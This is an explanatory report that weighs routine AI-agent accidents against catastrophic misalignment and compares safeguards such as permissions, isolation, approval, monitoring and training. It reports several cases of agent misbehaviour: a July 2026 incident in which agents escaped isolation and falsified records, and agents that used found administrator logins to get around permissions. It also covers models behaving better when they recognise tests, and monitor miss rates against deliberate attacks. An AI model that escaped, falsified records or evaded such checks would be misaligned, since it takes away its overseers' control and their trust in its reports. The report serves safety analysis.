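Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with people remaining in control. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting organisations to adopt them, and argue that the later stages are slow.

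Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, before better measurements ruled out a collision. They also doubt that companies would give an AI system control of anything vital until it had proved reliable in less important work, where its faults would be noticed.

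"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, harms such as discrimination, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than catastrophic risks. It favours making society more resilient over restricting who can build advanced AI, because restrictions could concentrate power in a few companies.

Even if there is a 90% chance that the risk is zero, a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000 a year makes the average 1 in 10,000 a year, the middle probability in the running example. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such probabilities and could fairly ask where the 10% came from.

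The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face partly supports both sides. As Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, the agents misbehaved during a test, before anyone had given them control of a critical system such as a power grid. But OpenAI failed to notice for days, so trying agents on less important work first is a safeguard only if someone monitors them closely.

### Vivid and dreaded outcomes

Psychologists have good evidence that dread distorts people's sense of risk. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked students how much they would pay to avoid a hypothetical loss of $20 or a painful electric shock:

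| Outcome to avoid | Median price at a 1% chance | Median price at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The chance of a shock rose 99-fold, but the amount people would pay to avoid it rose by less than half. Someone who thinks about human extinction this way might find a 1-in-100,000 chance almost as alarming as a 1-in-1,000 chance, although the expected loss is 100 times smaller.

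A vivid cause can also make an event seem more likely. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, asked people how much they would pay for life insurance for a flight. On average, they offered $14.12 for cover against death from terrorism and $12.03 for cover against death from any cause, which includes terrorism.

It is less clear that such distortions dominate opinion about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, and messages about jobs and children worked best. Experts' worries don't depend only on how dramatic a risk is, either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. People's overreliance on AI, a fairly undramatic risk, ranked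 eighth among the experts' top concerns but only twentieth by severity.

Extinction also seems to be less prominent among AI researchers' concerns than in headlines. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, and an article by a team member reports that the answers suggest little concern about an existential threat. This is compatible with the median estimate of 5% in the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about something else.

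### Testing the distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI's existential risks, another's were about its immediate risks, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

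The existential headlines did make people more worried about existential risks. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by about a quarter of a point on a 5-point scale in the first and third experiments. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms were mixed:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
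| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the 0.18 rise was statistically significant after correction for the large number of hypotheses. The 0.42 fall in perceived impact came very close to significance and is the only result that fits the distraction claim. It disappeared in the larger third experiment. That experiment's published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so its result is hard to reconcile with an average fall of more than about 0.2 points. Every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

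These are good experiments, but they test only part of the critics' claim. Participants read a handful of headlines once, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. Participants could also raise their concern about one harm without lowering it for another, but with a fixed budget, spending more on one harm leaves less for the others. And the experiments measured the opinions of people who take online surveys rather than the decisions of legislators or donors.

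No other team appears to have replicated the result yet. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people who treat AI as human, accepts the result as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals. It leaves open whether talk of catastrophe changes what institutions fund, study and regulate.

### Where regulators, researchers and donors look

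*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on regulation. It reports how many of 684 enacted and proposed US federal documents about AI, from January 2020 to January 2026, mentioned each of 24 risks. The table shows some of the results.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
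| Security flaws and attacks | 332 | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Interactions between AI agents | 9 | 1 |

Unreliable AI, the cause closest to routine accidents, appears in almost seven times as many documents as AI that pursues its own goals. This seems inconsistent with the claim that fear of misalignment dominates federal policy. But inequality and worse jobs, two of the present harms critics want regulators to address, get as little attention as misalignment. Hung and colleagues find that regulators pay most attention to risks that fit established categories, such as privacy and security, and less to harms that are indirect, build up slowly or have no one clearly responsible for them. That pattern looks more like a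 bias toward familiar, measurable harms than a contest between present and future harms.

The counts are a rough measure. They give a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order, rely on a language model's classifications, and leave out general laws that also apply to AI. The data end before the attacks of summer 2026.

Research at AI companies gives the critics better support. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability by five leading companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, such as medical and financial settings, misinformation or invented answers.

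Fear of catastrophe is probably not the main reason. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company has little to gain from publishing its products' failures. They also point out that outsiders can't see the logs they would need to study those failures. Much alignment research also has nothing to do with catastrophe, because companies use its methods to make chatbots follow instructions.

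The charitable funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave roughly $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.9 billion in 2026. These totals are approximate because many entries are guesses, some money appears twice, and the largest funder's figures include other catastrophic risks. The bulletin doesn't cover money for reducing AI's present harms, so it can't show how donors divide their giving between those harms and AI safety.

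Even a complete breakdown of the funding wouldn't show that one cause had taken money from the other. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, supports about a dozen causes, so a dollar it didn't spend on AI safety might go to global health rather than research on biased algorithms.

### Reporting what nobody has measured

An analyst can replace each blank with a range and state where the range comes from. For the running example, the table might look like this:

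| Source of loss | Expected annual loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, counted at the $1,000 minimum | $0.5 billion to $1.8 billion | Sample of tasks |
| Extra cost of accidents above the minimum | $1 billion to $10 billion | Judgement about the tail index |
| Accidents below $1,000 | $20 million to $2 billion | Guess that 1 million to 100 million tasks each lose $20 |
| $1 trillion catastrophe | $10 million to $3.3 billion | Judgement about probability |
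| Extinction | $820 million to $273 billion | The same judgement, plus a guess that 1 in 100 catastrophes kills everyone |

Only the first row is based on counting, and the other rows are based on judgment. About $10 billion of the $11 billion accident total depends on an assumption about the tail, so it would be wrong to present that total as hard data and the catastrophe figures as speculation.

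Ranges can also mislead, because an analyst can make any harm look enormous by inventing a very high upper limit, or negligible by picking a low one. Both ends of the range therefore need a stated reason. If the analyst can't give one, "unknown, but not zero" is more honest than a number, provided it appears next to the total and not in a footnote.

The analyst should also ask someone who expects the opposite answer to review the estimate. Suppose the office uses the 1-in-10,000 probability and ranks accidents first, at $11 billion a year against $8.3 billion for catastrophes, including extinction. A reviewer who worries more about misalignment might point out that a tail index of 2 would cut the accident total to $2 billion, which reverses the ranking. If the office had started with that lower total and ranked catastrophe first, a sceptical reviewer could reply that perhaps only 1 in 10,000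 catastrophes would kill everyone. The catastrophe total would then be about $180 million, and accidents would rank first again.

Existing evidence can't rule out either change. The office should therefore publish the ranking together with the two assumptions that would reverse it.

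## Choosing safeguards when one budget serves both risks

A safeguard is worth the losses it prevents, so an office that knew which risk was larger would still have to decide which safeguards to buy, because the larger risk may be harder to reduce. Some safeguards reduce both risks, while others prevent accidental file deletion but do nothing about an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) identifies six ways that AI causes harm, including misuse, AI errors and failures of human oversight, based on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database. Hoffmann concludes that no single kind of safeguard will prevent them all. Performance tests can reduce errors, for example, but they don't help when a supervisor isn't paying attention. None of the six categories specifically covers a system with a goal of its own, so past incidents are a poor guide to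 what would stop one.

Unlike a mistaken agent, one with an unintended goal might try to defeat a safeguard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent might go further than the user wanted, misjudge the damage, follow instructions planted by an attacker, or pursue its own goal. Anthropic had not seen the last one in practice when it published the list. Its software blocks the action in all four cases, which works as long as the agent can't get around the block.

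### Permissions and test environments

Narrow permissions limit what an error can affect. An agent that can read invoices but not pay them can't send money to the wrong supplier by mistake. The same limit stops an agent that wants to send the money, provided it has no other route to the account. In Kaya and colleagues' experiments, a few agents got around their permissions by using an administrator's login details that they found in a table.

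People also loosen permissions to save time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had turned off permission prompts, either entirely or for a broad class of commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

An isolated test environment gives the agent a copy of the data and no connection to live systems, so its mistakes damage only the copy. It also confines an agent with unintended goals as long as the isolation holds, but OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment in July 2026. Anthropic calls isolation safe but laborious because staff have to configure each new ability, and it says any network access weakens the isolation. Even so, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends isolated environments when software already checks the agent's actions.

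### Backups and undo

Backups make accidents less harmful but not less frequent. They work best for files and databases, since nobody can reliably take back an email or a payment. They also have to be out of the agent's reach, unlike the automatic backups in the DataTalks.Club accident.

A backup would help people rebuild after an attack by misaligned agents, but it wouldn't remove those agents from a power grid. Most of the evidence for backups comes from individual cases, such as the rollback that restored the Replit customer's data.

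### Approval by people and by software

Human approval is meant to stop errors before they do harm, but people who see many requests tend to accept them. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of its coding agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of its whole plans, which suggests that people review better when they make fewer, larger decisions.

The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one harmless request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. They rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Software that automatically checks each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

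Using both the software and the testers would have helped very little. The software missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. If the testers and the software had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16. An analyst who multiplies the miss rates of two safeguards can therefore overestimate their combined effect.

The testers knew they were being evaluated and weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the agent and reports that business customers who use the automatic check complete about 25% more code changes. In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 10% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to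 live systems.

Approval can stop an agent with unintended goals only if the reviewer understands what the action will do, and a capable agent may understand that better than the reviewer does. Anthropic's check leaves out the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one can't affect the result. Apollo Research tested the check with artificial attacks more malicious than anything Anthropic expects its agent to do unprompted. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements.

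With a 7% miss rate, the risk grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 52%. Limiting the number of attempts is therefore part of the safeguard. Anthropic's software goes back to requiring human approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

### Activity monitoring

Monitoring shortens accidents. If an agent applies the wrong exchange rate all day, noticing the error after one hour instead of eight prevents seven eighths of the wrong payments. Experienced users seem to prefer monitoring. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they approve fewer steps than new users but interrupt the agent more often.

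Monitoring works against an agent with unintended goals only if the agent can't avoid or alter the record and somebody can stop it in time. The July 2026 attack went undetected for days, and some of the agents falsified records. There is also little evidence that monitoring reduces losses, since Xu and colleagues assumed the savings from their log-based interventions.

Anthropic recommends watching both an agent's actions and its recorded reasoning. Blocking dangerous actions can stop a model even if it conceals its reasoning, and reading the record may reveal the purpose of actions that look harmless.

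### Training

Reliability training makes an agent better at what it is trying to do, for instance by teaching it to check a file's contents before deleting it. This should reduce accidents directly. Trout and colleagues cite published tests that show sustained gains in accuracy, though consistency has improved more slowly than capability. But if an agent has the wrong goal, greater reliability could make it more dangerous.

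Alignment training is meant to give the agent the intended goal. It can also prevent ordinary losses, because some agents do damage by exceeding their instructions. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Better training might have made it ask first. Alignment training is the only safeguard here that acts directly on an unintended goal, but developers have no direct way to confirm that it has worked.

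### Incident reporting

Incident reports help firms avoid repeating one another's accidents. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which turned pooled data on medical malpractice claims into advice on good practice. They credit it with helping to reduce deaths sharply. Hoffmann considers incident reporting an essential policy tool because new uses of AI will cause harms that nobody has planned for.

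Reporting can reduce the risk of catastrophe if there are precursor events and people act on them, but not if the first serious event is the catastrophe itself.

| Safeguard | Effect on accidents | Against a capable agent with unintended goals | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Limit what an error can reach | Work if the limits hold | Individual cases and small experiments |
| Isolated test environments | Confine errors to a copy | Work if the isolation holds | Individual cases, including the July 2026 escape |
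| Backups and undo | Make losses smaller | Restore data but not control | Individual cases |
| Human approval | Stops a few errors in advance | Weak if reviewers can't judge the action | A company experiment with 1,053 testers |
| Activity monitoring | Shortens accidents | Works if the record is honest and someone can intervene | Simulations, and a failure in July 2026 |
| Reliability training | Reduces errors | None, or makes the agent more effective | Tests of accuracy and consistency |
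| Alignment training | Stops agents exceeding instructions | Acts on the goal itself | Tests that a model may recognise |
| Incident reporting | Prevents repeated accidents | Works only if there are warnings | Precedents in medicine and aviation |

### When fewer accidents don't mean less danger

A firm can reduce its agents' accident rate without correcting their goals. Suppose that in every 10 million tasks, agents cause 10,000 losses through error and one by pursuing an unintended goal. Training that removes 90% of the errors would reduce total losses by almost exactly 90%, and the firm could not tell from that total that its agents were still pursuing unintended goals as often as before.

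Tests of a model's goals can mislead because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that training models not to act covertly sharply reduced covert behaviour, but that part of the reduction may have come from models recognising the tests.

Suppose an agent behaves well in all 10,000 trials of a safety test. If it treats every trial like real work, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is 3 in 10,000. If it recognises 90% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those, only 1,000 trials are informative and the bound rises to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the result is no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Error rates in tests should predict error rates in real work more reliably, because recognising a test doesn't give an agent a skill it lacks.

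Fewer accidents can also lead people to grant agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that its coding agent works nine times longer between interruptions with automatic checks than it did under the previous default. Longer runs are largely the purpose of the product, and the figure doesn't show that users also give the agent access to more important systems. But a firm whose agents seldom make mistakes has an obvious reason to grant that access.

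The extra access could add more expected loss than the safeguard removes. Suppose better training halves the running example's $11 billion accident total, saving $5.5 billion a year. Suppose also that firms respond by letting agents run more critical systems, which raises the annual chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe from 0.05% to 0.08%. This adds $6 billion a year to the expected loss from catastrophe, so the total expected loss rises by $0.5 billion a year.

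### Heinrich's triangle

Many safety managers have believed that preventing small accidents also prevents large ones. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who studied industrial accidents in the 1930s and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 incidents with no injury. Safety managers call this pattern Heinrich's triangle, with the major injury at the top.

The triangle combines a claim about the ratio of small accidents to large ones with a claim that both have the same causes. Even if the ratio were right, reducing small accidents would prevent large ones only if they shared causes. Suppose a factory has 300 falls for every explosion. If better flooring halves the number of falls, the ratio drops to 150 to one, but the number of explosions stays the same.

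Critics also dispute Heinrich's numbers. No one can check his original data, which no longer exist, and a critic quoted in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* objects that Heinrich relied on supervisors' accident reports. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* (2008) found widely varying ratios in studies of medication errors and emergency department visits, and a pattern in British road accidents that contradicted a fixed ratio.

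In *Triangular fallacy*, Marriott argues that minor and major accidents share few causes, so effort spent on minor ones draws attention away from the dangers that kill people. Taubitz, a former safety director at General Motors, told *Safety+Health* that faith in the accident triangle made it hard to convince senior managers that deaths had different causes from sprains.

The best test of the triangle gives it partial support. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, used records from more than 25,000 American mines between 2000 and 2012. They calculated how much each extra incident at a mine multiplied the odds of a death there the next year:

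| Type of incident | Alone | After adjusting for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the apparent link comes from size, since a mine with more working hours has more incidents of every kind. After the adjustment for size, the two middle effects were small enough to be due to chance, but the events with no injury still predicted deaths. About three quarters of these events were falls of rock from a mine's roof or face, which could easily have killed someone.

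Yorio and Moore found no fixed ratio between smaller incidents and deaths, but they conclude that reducing the incidents should reduce deaths by some unknown proportion. Their data can't fully establish this, because a badly run mine might have more of both without one leading to the other. The rock falls suggest that it is more useful to look for small events that could have become a large one.

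### The Texas City refinery

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 shows what can happen when managers watch the wrong small events. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), workers pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any. Faulty instruments gave no warning of the high level. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. The accident killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion.

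BP had judged the refinery's safety mainly by injuries to individual workers. In July 2004, managers there reported their best injury rate ever, although the site had fatal accidents that year. Between 2002 and 2004, releases of dangerous material from equipment rose from 399 to 607 a year, an increase far too large to be chance. BP's executives considered intervening but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

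The refinery did have relevant warnings. In the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three quarters of the tower's start-ups, and workers hadn't reported it. Eight earlier incidents had also involved the same vent system, but BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents.

Incentives made the neglect worse. Managers completed 95% of their planned actions on major hazards in 2002, but only 79% in 2004. The manager responsible for this work said the rate had fallen since BP stopped counting it towards bonuses in 2003. The refinery also chose to rely more on staff following procedures and less on new equipment, because this required less capital.

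For a firm that uses agents, deleted files and wrong payments are like the refinery's minor injuries. They are worth preventing, but a low count is weak evidence about misalignment. Attempts to get around access limits, falsified records and unauthorised communication between agents are more like the escapes of dangerous material. A firm should report these incidents separately and avoid tying managers' bonuses to the accident count alone.

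Suppose a firm's agents cause 1,000 accidents and make two attempts to get around access limits in one year, then cause 600 accidents and make five attempts the next. A combined count would fall by about 40%. The rise from two attempts to five could be chance, but the firm should still investigate each attempt.

The comparison with a refinery is limited because an AI agent, unlike liquid in a tower, may behave differently when it is watched. A count of attempted violations may therefore fall because agents have become safer or because they have become better at avoiding detection. Small accidents and catastrophes can share a cause. An agent with unnecessary administrator rights can delete a database by mistake or misuse it on purpose, so removing those rights reduces both dangers.

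### Spending the same money three ways

Suppose a government can afford one of three measures, all at the same price. Measure A cuts the $11 billion accident total by 20%, which saves $2.2 billion a year. Measure B lowers the annual chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe from 0.05% to 0.04%, which saves an expected $2 billion a year. Measure C cuts accidents by 12% and lowers the chance of the catastrophe to 0.045%. It saves $1.32 billion on accidents and an expected $1 billion on catastrophe, for a total of $2.32 billion a year, which is more than A or B saves.

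The saving from measure B is much harder to check than the saving from measure A. Reviewers could detect a 20% fall in the accident rate by examining about 350,000 tasks with measure A and as many without it. Detecting a fall from 0.05% to 0.04% in the annual chance of a catastrophe would take hundreds of thousands of years of records.

If measure B removes a fifth of the risk and measure C a tenth, whatever the starting probability, the savings are:

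| Annual chance of a $20 trillion loss | Measure A | Measure B | Measure C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $2.2 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 1 in 2,000 | $2.2 billion | $2 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 1 in 300 | $2.2 billion | $13.3 billion | $8 billion |

Measure C is the best choice only if the annual chance is between about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 1,500, a narrow range around the break-even probability. But it never comes last in the table, so it appeals to officials who can't agree on a probability. If they gave the three rows equal weight, measure B would have the highest average saving, at $5.2 billion, almost entirely because of the last row.

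These savings also assume that the measures work as claimed. If capable agents could get around measure B, it would save nothing. Measure A could save less than estimated. With a tail index of 1.1, half of the total harm from accidents comes from those above $1 million, so a measure that prevented a fifth of the smaller accidents and none of the larger ones would save only $1.1 billion.

Narrower permissions and better isolation are the most promising candidates for a measure like C because they limit damage from both errors and unintended goals. A government could also concentrate on the few agents with access to critical systems. If these agents do 1 million of the billion tasks, spending an extra $100 on each would cost $100 million a year. If the annual chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe is 1 in 2,000, the spending would pay for itself by removing 1% of that risk, even if it prevented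 no accidents. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it would have to remove half of the risk.
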